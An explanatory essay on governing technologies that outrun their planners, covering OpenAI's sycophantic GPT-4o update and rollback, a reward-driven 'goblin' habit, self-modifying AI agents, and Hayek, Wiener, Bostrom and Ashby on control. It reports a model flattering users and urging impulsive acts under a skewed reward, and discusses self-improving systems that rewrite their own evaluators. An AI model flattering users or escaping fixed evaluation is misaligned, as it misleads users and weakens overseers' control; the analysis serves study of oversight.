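# Governing complex technologies that outrun their planners, including self-modifying AI

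## What does it mean for a technology to outrun its planners?

Governing a complex technology means deciding what it may do, watching what it does, and correcting it when the two differ. Designers, companies and states all take part. A planner is anyone who decides in advance what a technology should do. A regulator is anything that keeps a system within set bounds, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. In law, a regulator is a public body with power to make or enforce rules. Economists, accident researchers, computer scientists and students of cybernetics (the science of control and communication in machines and living things) have all asked how well governance can work when a technology behaves in ways its designers did not foresee, or changes faster than the bodies that oversee it. Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises both problems at once, since some AI systems rewrite parts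 of their own code and others help build their successors.

A small example is the update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind the chatbot ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. After the update, the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage such behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains a model by scoring its answers with a set of reward signals and adjusting it to produce more of the answers that score well. The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal that drew on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that the combination weakened the main reward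 signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and it released the update.

### Three gaps

"Outrun" can mean that planners cannot predict what a technology will do, that they cannot respond in time, or that they can no longer change it. GPT-4o's short history includes examples of all three.

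OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so they knew what kind of failure to expect, but not that this particular combination of changes would cause it. The company has since added sycophancy tests, which should help with that problem, but it concedes that its evaluations will not catch everything.

The response gap concerns time. The release finished on a Friday, and by Sunday staff could see something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about another 24 hours. Five days from first release to full removal is quick, but ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company's timeline doesn't mention any public authority.

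A response can also come too late when a problem develops over months. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward happened to favour metaphors with creatures in them. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, probably in part because OpenAI reused some of the models' outputs as training material. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. It had the same habit, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool to limit mentions of goblins. The habit did little harm, but a more harmful one could also carry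 over to a new model before anyone diagnosed it.

The entrenchment gap appeared with GPT-4o in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew the older model. Users protested, and within days chief executive Sam Altman said that paying customers could keep it (Fortune, 2026). Some wanted time to move their creative work, and they liked the model's warmth. OpenAI (2026) later set its retirement from ChatGPT for 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which would be half a million people on a base of 500 million. A week before that date, people posted thousands of messages about GPT-4o in the chat of a live podcast where Altman was a guest.

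This is a mild case of entrenchment, since the company delayed the retirement by about six months and then carried it out. The general problem is called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life nobody knows its effects, and by the time people know them, the technology is hard to change. Better tests narrow the prediction gap, and a fast rollback narrows the response gap, but neither helps much once customers rely on the technology for their work or have become attached to it.

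### Complicated and complex systems

OpenAI tests many small changes separately, combines them, and then tests the result. The separate tests gave little warning of how the combination would behave, which is typical of complex systems. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) distinguishes these from complicated systems. A complicated system may have many parts, but someone with enough expertise can predict its behaviour by taking it apart and studying the pieces. Most traditional engineering is of this kind. The behaviour of a complex system comes from interactions between its parts, so it cannot be predicted by studying each part alone. Size does not determine which kind a system is, since a large airliner may be complicated and a small market complex.

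Paz lists the properties that make complex systems hard to govern, and they match the three gaps fairly well. Effects are out of proportion to causes (non-linearity), and some outcomes can't be traced to any single part (emergence), so the system's behavior is harder to predict. Firms and users adapt to each rule, and their adaptations feed back into the system, often after a delay, so regulators see the results late. Some developments, such as one company's dominance of a market, are hard or impossible to reverse (path dependence).

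The example in Paz's paper is a rule against discrimination in automated hiring. The regulator classes hiring software as high-risk and demands bias audits and human oversight. Firms respond by splitting the software into a pre-filter, a recommender, a human sign-off and a later review, each of which falls below the high-risk threshold. Discrimination now arises from the way the pieces work together, which no audit covers. Small firms that cannot afford such arrangements leave the market.

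The story is plausible, but Paz constructed it to illustrate a mechanism and measured nothing. It also doesn't support the paper's larger claim that no refinement of risk assessment will make it work for complex systems, because a rule that covered the whole hiring process, rather than each component, would catch the firms in this example.

A complex technology can still be explained. OpenAI found a good explanation for the goblins in its models' outputs, though about two model generations late. It compared training outputs that contained creature words with outputs for the same task that did not, and found that the reward for the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

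### Control and command

Judging whether planners are losing control requires a definition of control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that much of the writing on the subject never gives one. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, whose outcome is not already certain, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, people don't control the sunrise, because it would happen anyway, or a lottery they hope to win, because they can't win it reliably.

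Chin and colleagues separate the entity that sets a goal, which may be a person, a company or a loose research community, from the system it uses to reach that goal. Their account of control differs from the everyday picture of a person commanding a machine. In their example, a farmer who cannot cook goes hungry despite a fine harvest. To be in control, an entity must be able to set and revise goals. Its system needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough different responses for the disturbances it meets (cyberneticians call this requisite variety). The goals of the system's parts must also agree well enough with the goal of the whole.

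By this definition, OpenAI had command of GPT-4o throughout but lost control of it for several days. It could rewrite the model's instructions overnight and replace the model in a day. But the model flattered users instead of being the balanced assistant OpenAI wanted, and the sensing part of the loop did not detect this until Sunday.

Control is also possible without command, as when a government steers an industry through constraints and incentives. And people can lose control without any machine gaining it. Chin and colleagues mention, for example, a court swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. The court can no longer do its work reliably, though no AI system has taken it over.

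Some social theorists think it is a mistake to speak of controlling social systems. Chin and colleagues discuss Watson and Brezovec, who hold that outsiders can only "perturb" a social system and never control it. Paz similarly wants regulators to think of intervention instead of control. Chin and colleagues reply that these critics recommend observing how a system works and shaping its conditions, which is very close to what Chin and colleagues mean by control. They seem right. A regulator who perturbs an industry, watches what happens, revises the rule and reliably ends up with cleaner air controls air quality, even if the method goes by another name.

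But their definition lets whoever sets the goal decide what counts as "plausible" and "reliable", so a planner can count as having control just by choosing a less ambitious goal. A claim that somebody controls a technology therefore means little without the goal it refers to.

### Three levels of self-modification

Self-modifying AI makes lasting changes to its own code, tools, memory or weights. A chatbot that rereads its draft and fixes a mistake is not self-modifying by this definition, because the improvement disappears when the task ends. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that researchers use similar terms ("self-refine", "self-play", "self-evolve") for very different ambitions.

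An AI agent pursues a goal by acting, observing the result and acting again. It has two main parts. The model is a network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The scaffold, or harness, is the ordinary program code around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) writes the agent as a pair (W, C), where W is the weights and C is the scaffold code, a useful way to tell the two levels apart.

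At the lowest level, an agent edits its scaffold, which changes C but not W. The scaffold is text and code, so an agent that can edit files can edit it. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) recounts how the practice developed. Engineers first wrote scaffolds by hand, then researchers had one agent invent programs for others, and then a coding agent named SICA used basic file-editing tools to rewrite its own codebase and did better on benchmarks. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that these changes are usually faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model.

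A change that is easier to reverse is not necessarily easier to foresee. *Audit the Scaffold* warns against treating frozen weights as proof that a system is predictable. The weights plausibly limit what the system can ultimately do, but within that limit an agent that keeps writing itself new tools may keep gaining abilities. This arrangement is not unusual. Inspect, the testing framework published by the UK AI Security Institute, includes an agent that can write and run its own code during a test. An inspector who examines only the model would miss what the scaffold, the code and tools around the model, allows the system to do.

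At the next level a model changes its own weights or memory. It may generate its own training data, or score its own answers and learn from the scores. It may also update its weights while in use, which is called test-time training. *SIA* (2026) describes a system that combines this level with the one below. The system edits its scaffold until the gains plateau, then changes its weights.

The classification of memory is a matter of convention. Ren and colleagues count it as scaffold because it sits outside the network. This report groups it with the weights because both hold what a system has learned from experience. Changes at this level don't always last longer than changes to the scaffold. According to Chen and colleagues, test-time changes to weights persist for a session, whereas changes to scaffold, skills and memory can accumulate indefinitely.

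At the highest level, AI does the research behind its successor. It proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and designs training methods, producing a new pair (W′, C′). If the successor then builds the next system, the loop is recursive self-improvement. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" refers to. The question is fair at this level, because improvement passes from one system to another, and what improves is closer to a whole research operation, with its staff and computers, than to a single program. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a halfway case called AIDE², which searches for better scaffold code for a research agent and judges each version by the research it produces on a fixed budget. The evaluation group METR has estimated that AI assistance is already speeding up progress at Anthropic,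 which develops the Claude models.

All three levels need an evaluator to judge which version is better, such as a proof checker, a test suite, another model or a person. In nearly all the papers that Chen and colleagues surveyed, systems use an automatic signal to select improvements, and people audit the outcome. The survey may miss the most advanced practice, because companies at the frontier publish only part of what they do. When a system also rewrites its evaluator, no fixed outside standard remains. Goal-setting, which is half of control on Chin and colleagues' definition, has then begun to pass from people to the system. The thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o, by contrast, was a crude evaluator that people had chosen and could remove.

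### Wiener, Good, Ellul and Winner

These worries are older than the systems. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, raised them in *Science* in May 1960. His essay, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), disputed a comfortable belief of the time that a machine can produce only what its makers put in and must therefore always stay open to their correction. He pointed to checkers programs that could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

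Wiener's main argument is about speed and does not require a machine cleverer than people. Humans may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, but the understanding may come long after the machine has finished its task, just as a driver may see a wall too late to avoid it. Wiener thought lacking information was as dangerous as lacking power. A patient with ataxia has sound muscles but falls over because he cannot sense where his limbs are. The owner of a bottle factory who programs it for maximum output may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere once a machine has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want.

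Arthur Samuel, who had written a checkers program that learned, replied to Wiener in the same journal that September. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine has no will, and that its apparent intentions are its programmer's or follow from them by the programmer's rules. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks machines have wills of their own, but it doesn't refute Wiener's point about time. OpenAI set every reward in the GPT-4o update and was still surprised by the result.

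I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, added the idea of self-improvement in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good believed that human survival depended on building such a machine early, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. In his best-known sentence, he called it the last invention people need ever make, and Ren and colleagues quote those words at the head of their survey. The longer version in The Decoder's *The Coming Technological Singularity* includes the often omitted condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

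I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that machines would design better machines and set off an intelligence explosion in the twentieth century. This did not happen. The weak step in his argument is assuming that machines able to design better machines would cause an explosion, since each round of improvement might be harder than the last. Chen and colleagues find that self-improvement in published work is still limited by computing power, the need for outside checks, and models' tendency to degrade when they train on their own output.

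Jacques Ellul, a French social theorist, made a much broader claim in *La Technique* (1954), published in English in 1964 as *The Technological Society* (The New Atlantis, *Confronting the Technological Society*). By "technique" he meant tools and processes together with the relations that bind them into a system. He argued that this system grows by its own logic, whatever anyone intends or thinks right. Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, traced the theme of runaway technology through political thought. His idea of "reverse adaptation" is more usable. It means that people adjust their ends to suit the means they have (Mars Hill Audio). A company takes a step in that direction when it wants good answers but begins to train for thumbs-up clicks because it can count them.

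The usual objection is that people and institutions make the choices, not technologies. Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, defends the power of ideas over technology. Wiener supports him here, having also written that the danger comes from "what man makes of" the machine. The record of GPT-4o supports the objection at every step. People at OpenAI added the new reward, launched the update despite some testers' doubts, rolled it back, restored the model when customers complained and later retired it.

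Defenders of Ellul can answer that a long series of choices may lead somewhere nobody chose, as happened with the flattery. But that is much weaker than the thesis that technology develops by itself, and the objection succeeds against that stronger thesis. The three gaps still exist, because they require only people who make choices and lack the foresight, time or power to reverse them, not machines with a will of their own.

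## Can a central authority know enough to direct a complex technology?

OpenAI's staff knew that GPT-4o might flatter its users, but they did not know that the April 2025 update would make it do so. Friedrich Hayek, an economist and critic of central planning, held that anyone who tries to direct a complex order from the centre will be in roughly the same position. He was writing about economies, but opponents of AI regulation now use his argument. It contains two claims about knowledge that are easy to confuse, and how well it applies to AI depends on which claim they use.

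The argument grew out of a dispute over socialism. In 1920 the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a state that owned all the factories and machines would have no market prices for them, so it could not tell an efficient use from a wasteful one. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner answered in the 1930s that a planning board could set the prices itself. Lange proposed that the board correct them by trial and error, as a market does.

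### Two claims about knowledge

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues that everyone plans, and that the dispute is over whether one authority should plan for everyone. If a single mind had all the relevant facts, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of logic. But the facts are scattered among millions of people, in fragments that are incomplete and often contradictory. A panel of experts may well have the best scientific knowledge, but it lacks "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". Hayek's examples of people with such knowledge include a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty tramp steamers and someone who knows that a certain machine is standing idle.

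Hayek thought that if all these people reported to the centre, their reports would leave out what mattered. Statisticians lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be crucial for a given decision. Some knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people show it in what they do but can't fully put it into words. The 1945 essay does not use the term, but *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, a study of Hayek's method, notes that he later allowed for knowledge that people are not explicitly aware of. The expert testers who said that GPT-4o felt slightly off seem to have had knowledge of this kind, which no test score captured.

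Hayek's solution was to leave decisions to the "man on the spot" and let prices supply the rest of what that person needs to know. Suppose a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin. The price of tin rises, and its users economise or switch to substitutes. Makers of the substitutes then adjust too. Almost all of these people act without knowing, or needing to know, why tin has become scarce.

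The argument so far concerns dispersed knowledge, which somebody has but the planner does not. Hayek also claimed that some of the necessary knowledge does not exist until people act. He hinted at this in 1945, when he described businesses making new arrangements every day in light of circumstances nobody knew the day before. He made it central to a later lecture, in which he called competition a "discovery procedure". Boettke and Giguère put the claim most plainly in *Markets and Machines*, a 2026 restatement, where they write that prices are outputs of the market, not inputs to it. When lithium becomes more expensive, the new price comes out of bargaining between buyers and sellers, and without that bargaining a planner would have no price to collect.

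The two claims call for different remedies. If knowledge is dispersed, an authority can try to gather it through reporting duties, sensors or inspectors, or it can leave the decision to the people who have it. If the knowledge does not exist yet, someone has to discover it by trying something. Few users of GPT-4o could have said in advance how much they would miss it, and OpenAI found out by withdrawing the model. An agent that rewrites its own tools is a harder case of the same kind. A regulator can require its owner to report every tool it has now, but the owner cannot report tools the agent has not yet written.

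A central authority can experiment too, so the second claim is not by itself an argument for markets. Under competition, though, many people try different things at once, and they lose their own money when they are wrong. A central authority is more likely to try one thing everywhere.

### Pattern prediction

Hayek considered how much planners can foresee without all the facts in a 1964 essay on complex phenomena and again in his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974). In the lecture, he borrowed a distinction from the mathematician Warren Weaver. In unorganised complexity, as with the molecules of a gas, averages and frequencies are enough for good predictions. In organised complexity, the result also depends on how the individual elements connect, so predicting a particular event requires full information about each of them. Without that information, planners can make only pattern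 predictions, or forecasts of the general kind of behaviour a system will show.

Hayek gives the example of a ball game between players of about equal skill. A scientist who knew the state of every player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at each moment could probably predict the result, but nobody can find out these things. Still, anyone who knows the rules of various games can soon tell which one they are watching and what kinds of moves to expect.

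*Lesser Degrees of Explanation* makes the idea more exact by placing predictions on a scale from 0, for a statement with no content, to 1, for a precise prediction of a particular event. It compares a theory of a complex system to a set of equations with blanks for the facts. If the equations are complete but the blanks are empty, the theory gives a pattern prediction, which falls between 0 and 1 and moves higher as data fill the blanks. The paper calls the shortage of facts the data problem and adds a theory problem that Hayek never spelled out, which is that the equations themselves may lack terms. In that case, even complete data will not yield a precise prediction.

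In these terms, "a model that learns from users' approval will tend to flatter them" is a pattern prediction, while "this update will flatter people" predicts a particular event. The pattern prediction is falsifiable, and a company can use it to decide what to test for.

The idea can also protect a weak theory from scrutiny. In the 1974 lecture Hayek blamed unemployment on distorted relative prices and wages, then said that nobody could measure the distortion or test the explanation statistically. He did say that the explanation would be refuted if a general rise in wages, with a constant money supply, did not cause unemployment. But he was plainly more willing to excuse his own theory for lacking numbers than to credit his opponents' theory for having them. Anyone who cites complexity as an argument against a regulator should have to say what evidence would count in the regulator's favor.

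### Scientific forestry

The political scientist James C. Scott opens *Seeing Like a State* (1998) with a plan that failed because of what it left out. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much timber and revenue a forest would yield. Assistants marked every tree in a sample plot with a nail, using a different colour for each of five sizes, and then counted the trees by subtracting the nails they had left from the number they started with. Foresters used these surveys, and calculations about a standard tree (the *Normalbaum*), to draw up tables of expected yield. The tables left out the fodder, bedding, firewood, resin and medicines that villagers also took from the forest.

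Next the foresters remade the forest to fit the tables. They cleared the undergrowth and planted straight rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, all the same age. The first crop was a great success. Spruce takes about 80 years to mature, so the problems appeared only with the second crop, long after the planners were dead. Scott cites an estimate that two or three generations of pure spruce cut production by 20 to 30%. The first crop had lived off soil that the old mixed forest had built up, and the new forest could not renew it. Foresters later put up nesting boxes and raised ant colonies to replace some of what the clearing had removed.

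Hayek's two claims apply to different parts of this story. The villagers knew what they took from the forest, and officials could have asked them. But no villager could have told them what a second crop of pure spruce would do to the soil, because nobody had grown one. Finding out required a trial, and the foresters ran theirs over whole forests instead of a few plots.

Ignorance was only part of the problem. By the 1880s some foresters were warning that single-species stands brought disease and poorer soil, but others kept planting them because they yielded well and were easy to plan. Scott didn't mean the story as an argument for markets, because he thought large-scale capitalism simplified the world as drastically as states did. A timber company might well have planted the same rows.

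### Would a computer solve the problem?

Lange returned to the debate at the end of his life, in an essay published posthumously in 1967. In the 1930s Hayek and the economist Lionel Robbins had argued that no planning board could in practice solve the thousands of simultaneous equations that describe an economy. Lange answered that a computer could now solve them in less than a second. He saw the market as an old calculating device, which solves the equations by raising a price when demand exceeds supply and lowering it when supply exceeds demand. This process is slow and brings booms and slumps.

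He did not propose to abolish the market, because some problems were too big for any computer and markets in consumer goods already existed and worked. But he thought current prices were a poor guide to long-term investment, since investment changes the conditions that produced those prices. A new television industry, for example, creates its own demand for televisions. He argued that planners with computers could guide long-term investment in a way the market never had.

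Lange's proposal to use a computer is a good reply to the objection about equations. In 1974 Hayek agreed that a computer could easily produce the prediction if it had all the facts. But he denied that anyone could get all the facts, and Lange's computer had no way to collect them.

AI systems do help to collect local knowledge, and this has changed the debate. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI turns local and tacit knowledge into data that a headquarters can copy. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as the central office of a café chain and the managers of two of its cafés. Each party works harder the more it stands to gain, and what it gains depends on who owns the ovens and the premises. They use the model to work out which form of ownership gets the most from all three parties.

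Two numbers drive the result. The first, λ, is at least 1 and measures how much more an extra unit of effort produces when headquarters directs the assets of both cafés together. The second, α, lies between 0 and 1. It is the share of that effort's value that a manager could still realise alone, without headquarters. The parties divide the proceeds by a standard formula, the Shapley value, which pays each one its average contribution across the possible coalitions. Part of a manager's incentive is the same under either form of ownership. The rest is proportional to λ/6 if headquarters owns the assets, and to 1/6 + α/2 if the manager does. Central ownership therefore gives managers the stronger incentive when

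λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, that is, when λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the assets, so this condition is enough to make central ownership better overall. If managers could realise half the value of their effort on their own, coordination would have to multiply that value by more than 2.5 to meet the condition.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's assumption that only the manager can know what the neighbourhood likes, and that the ovens are worth nothing without that knowledge. Under this assumption, headquarters gains nothing from owning the ovens, and local ownership is always better. If AI makes the knowledge transferable, the assumption fails and the earlier condition applies again. In their example, analysts at Walmart's head office with detailed sales data may know more than a shopkeeper about which customers are loyal to peppermint ice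 cream. The model predicts larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find the early evidence largely consistent with this, but they also discuss conditions that would still favour decentralisation.

This is a serious answer to the claim about dispersed knowledge. It is a much weaker answer to the claim about knowledge that does not exist yet, because sales data record what people bought from the existing range and contain little information about a flavour nobody has sold. Data also change once people know what a planner will do with them. For example, a factory manager whose supplies depend on reporting a shortage has a reason to report one even when there is none. *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem* (Zou, 2025) lists truthful reporting and the gaming of metrics among the problems that comprehensive AI planning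 would face.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, argues in *The AI Calculation Debate* (2024) that the old argument over socialism and the new one over AI are in important respects the same. He says AI could not have predicted in 2006 that Barack Obama would win the presidency two years later, because the outcome depended on too many facts and on how people influenced one another. His best evidence is a contest, described in The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, in which 160 research teams used machine learning and years of data on families with unmarried parents to predict how those families would fare. The models did only slightly better than chance.

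That striking result shows what the methods of the time could extract from one dataset, and a better dataset might support better predictions. Planners also seldom need to know how one family will fare, just as an insurer can make money without knowing whose house will burn down. Sunstein concedes that AI may give accurate probability ranges even for complex systems, and that these ranges may narrow, though not by much for some problems. So AI may greatly improve pattern prediction, which is what most regulation needs.

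Boettke and Giguère criticise a more ambitious hope, quoting the complexity scientist J. Doyne Farmer, who wants to assemble data from every business on Earth and forecast financial crashes. They reply that AI can find patterns in the past, but that nobody has yet imagined much of what will matter tomorrow. They are right about the future, but they draw too sharp a contrast with AI, which can propose new products as well as analyse old ones, and can run trials. Some optimists even suggest that AI could simulate competition without any real competitors. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* criticises this argument, among several others, for blurring different kinds of knowledge. The criticism seems fair here, because a simulation can produce a price for a product that does not exist, but somebody still has to offer the product to find out whether the price was right.

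Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, wrote in Project Syndicate in 2023 that AI socialism poses only a superficial challenge to Hayek. He argued that even a planner who could do all the calculations would hold dangerous power. He pointed out that Stalin had enough information in the early 1930s and used it to extract grain from Ukraine while five million people starved. He thought the deeper challenge was that markets may no longer decentralise information. A couple of large companies were leading the development of AI, and much of humanity might come to get its information from the same model. People who share Hayek's aim of decentralisation may therefore have to support regulation to achieve it.

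### Neural networks as emergent orders

Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, applies Hayek's ideas about economies to the inside of an AI model. He was responding to a US Senate roadmap that suggested requirements for transparency, explainability and testing in high-risk uses of AI. Ball sees neural networks as emergent orders, meaning they result from human action but not from human design. Developers choose the data and the general architecture. Training then starts from random weights and adjusts them whenever the model predicts the next word badly, without anyone deciding what any single weight should do.

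The model has to compress vast amounts of text into a limited number of weights, so it packs several concepts into one artificial neuron. Researchers have used a second kind of AI model, the sparse autoencoder, to separate tens of millions of these concepts, and Ball admits that this has gone better than he expected. But he thinks much will remain unexplainable. He quotes Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, who has suggested that a large share of rare concepts may stay out of reach, like dark matter in astronomy. He also relies on the physicist Stephen Wolfram's notion of computational irreducibility, which holds that the only way to learn what some systems will do is to carry out every step. Ball concludes that rules that depend on perfect explainability will age badly, although he believes engineers can make models fairly, perhaps very, predictable.

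The conclusion is sound but modest, since the Senate roadmap did not require perfection. The comparison with markets also fails in an important respect, because Hayek's planner lacks the facts, whereas an engineer can measure every weight in a network exactly. Ball notices this and draws the deeper lesson that even perfect information may not bring understanding. But Hayek expected little difficulty once the planner had the facts. The difficulty with neural networks is closer to the theory problem, so they are not simply another instance of dispersed knowledge.

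The difference helps the regulator. If the only way to learn what a model does is to run it, a regulator can run it in thousands of test situations before the public uses it, which no planner can do with an economy. Hayek's own problem still applies after release, when the model interacts with users, rival firms and other software in circumstances that no test included.

### Is regulating AI a "fatal conceit"?

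"Fatal conceit" is Hayek's name for the belief that people can shape society to their wishes by design. *The fatal conceit of regulating artificial intelligence* (2025) uses the phrase to criticize Acemoglu, who had called for broad state regulation in an essay on the harms of AI. The article traces AI's global production chain and cites Leonard Read's essay about a pencil, which no single person knows how to make. It concludes that a central regulator would disregard knowledge dispersed among many people, and that markets and competition reduce risk better.

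Read's pencil example shows that nobody needs to direct the making of pencils, but limits on how people make them may still be justified. Pencil manufacturers work under laws on fraud, contracts and poisonous paint, and officials can enforce these laws without knowing how to make a pencil. Hayek himself accepted bans on certain poisons, limits on working hours and sanitary rules as compatible with competition in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). Thirty years later, he ended his Nobel lecture by recommending that people act like a gardener, who provides the right conditions for growth, rather than a craftsman, who shapes every detail.

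A craftsman's rule for AI would specify which rewards a company must use in training. To write it, the regulator would need to know how those rewards interact, which OpenAI itself did not know in April 2025. Pattern prediction is enough to write a gardener's rule, which would require any company to test for known kinds of failure before a wide release, keep the old version ready and report serious harm.

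General rules still require knowledge, however. Someone has to decide which models they cover and how much testing is enough, and companies will adapt to those decisions, as the firms in Paz's hiring example did. So Hayek's argument counts against detailed direction and, more weakly, against never revising general rules, but it doesn't support having no rules at all.

### Companies plan too

The article also treats the state as the only central planner, but a handful of companies decide what the most capable AI models will do for hundreds of millions of people. When OpenAI changed the rewards for GPT-4o, it changed how the model answered all of its users within two days. This fits what Hayek called the "halfway house" between central planning and competition, the delegation of planning to organised industries, or monopoly. He remarked that few people like it when they see it.

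Competition imposes some discipline on AI companies that a planning ministry doesn't face, because a user who dislikes one chatbot can switch to another. Zou argues that AI planning inside firms works best within a competitive order of this kind. But this discipline depends on prices and customers' choices carrying the relevant information, and they carry only what buyers and sellers care about. Users of tin economise because they pay for it. If an AI model helps someone commit fraud, the victim isn't a party to the sale, and the subscription price need not change. Competition may also fail to discourage flattery, since the small group of users who tried the GPT-4o update liked it.

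If no central authority can know enough to direct a complex technology, neither can a company's head office. That is a reason to let independent testers, courts or public bodies with overlapping powers examine what the company has overlooked.

### Errors that nobody survives

Trial and error has so far looked like the best way to deal with missing knowledge, but it works only if someone survives the error and can learn from it. When a firm misjudges the market for a new product, its owners lose money and other firms learn from the mistake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) what would happen if a single error could destroy the whole system.

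Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to careful policy. Nuclear weapons, for instance, happen to need materials that are hard to make. In his thought experiment, physicists in the 1930s instead discover that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery, and among millions of people, some would do it.

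Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent every crime, the world has no effective way to solve global problems of cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that some would use a weapon of mass destruction. Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not assert that it is true. The remedies he considers most general are strong global governance and extremely effective policing, which in the extreme case would involve constant surveillance of everybody.

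Hayek's preference for many independent trials becomes a weakness when a single trial could cause a catastrophe, because each additional experimenter adds another chance of one. As more people become able to build a dangerous AI system, the outcome depends more on the most reckless of them.

But an authority strong enough to prevent every such experiment might itself be an irreversible error. It would apply its mistakes everywhere, as the spruce planters did on a smaller scale, and it could silence anyone who pointed them out. Acemoglu's example of the famine shows that knowledge doesn't make such power safe, and Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance and global government could make lasting tyranny more likely. The authority would also have to recognise a black ball before anyone drew it. If it guessed wrongly, it might suppress a technology that people needed, perhaps to protect them from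 another danger.

The balance between the two risks varies from case to case, and pattern prediction helps to distinguish the cases. An authority that can recognise a kind of technology that would let a few people kill millions does not need to foresee a particular disaster. It can sometimes monitor a scarce material instead of watching everyone. Nuclear inspectors, for example, concentrate on uranium and plutonium, because nobody can build a bomb without one or the other and few can produce them in the necessary form. Such a narrow central power is easier to justify than general surveillance, and easier to abolish if it goes wrong. The case for a similar power over AI depends on whether the most dangerous systems will keep needing something as scarce and as easy to monitor.

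## How many different responses does a regulator need?

An authority can know a great deal about a technology and still fail to control it because it has too few ways to act. In the 1950s W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and an early figure in cybernetics, addressed this problem with his law of requisite variety, which gives the smallest number of different responses a regulator needs to keep outcomes within bounds. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, an online notebook about him, calls the law a very simple theorem with profound consequences. The law proves less than some writers on AI now claim when they cite it as proof that unaided humans cannot oversee fast machines.

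### Counting outcomes

Variety is the number of states an observer can tell apart. A coin has a variety of two, and a die has a variety of six.

Suppose the weather heats a room to 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees above its target. The room has a cooler with three settings, which remove 0, 1 or 2 degrees. The table shows how far from the target the room ends up.

| Heat from the weather | Cooler removes 0 | Cooler removes 1 | Cooler removes 2 |
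|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0** | −1 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | **0** | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | **0** |
| 3 | **3** | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | **3** | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | **3** |

All six numbers in any one column differ because the law assumes that different disturbances produce different outcomes if the regulator always responds in the same way.

A given temperature appears at most once in each of the three columns, so it can cover at most three of the six rows. The regulator has to pick one entry from each row, so its choices include at least two different temperatures. The entries in bold achieve this minimum, with the room either on target or 3 degrees too warm. In general, a regulator with R responses to D disturbances cannot reduce the number of outcomes below D/R.

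Logarithms turn the division into a subtraction. In bits, where one bit is a choice between two alternatives, the remaining variety is log₂(6) − log₂(3) = 2.58 − 1.58 = 1 bit, or two outcomes. The cooler would need six settings to hold the room at a single temperature.

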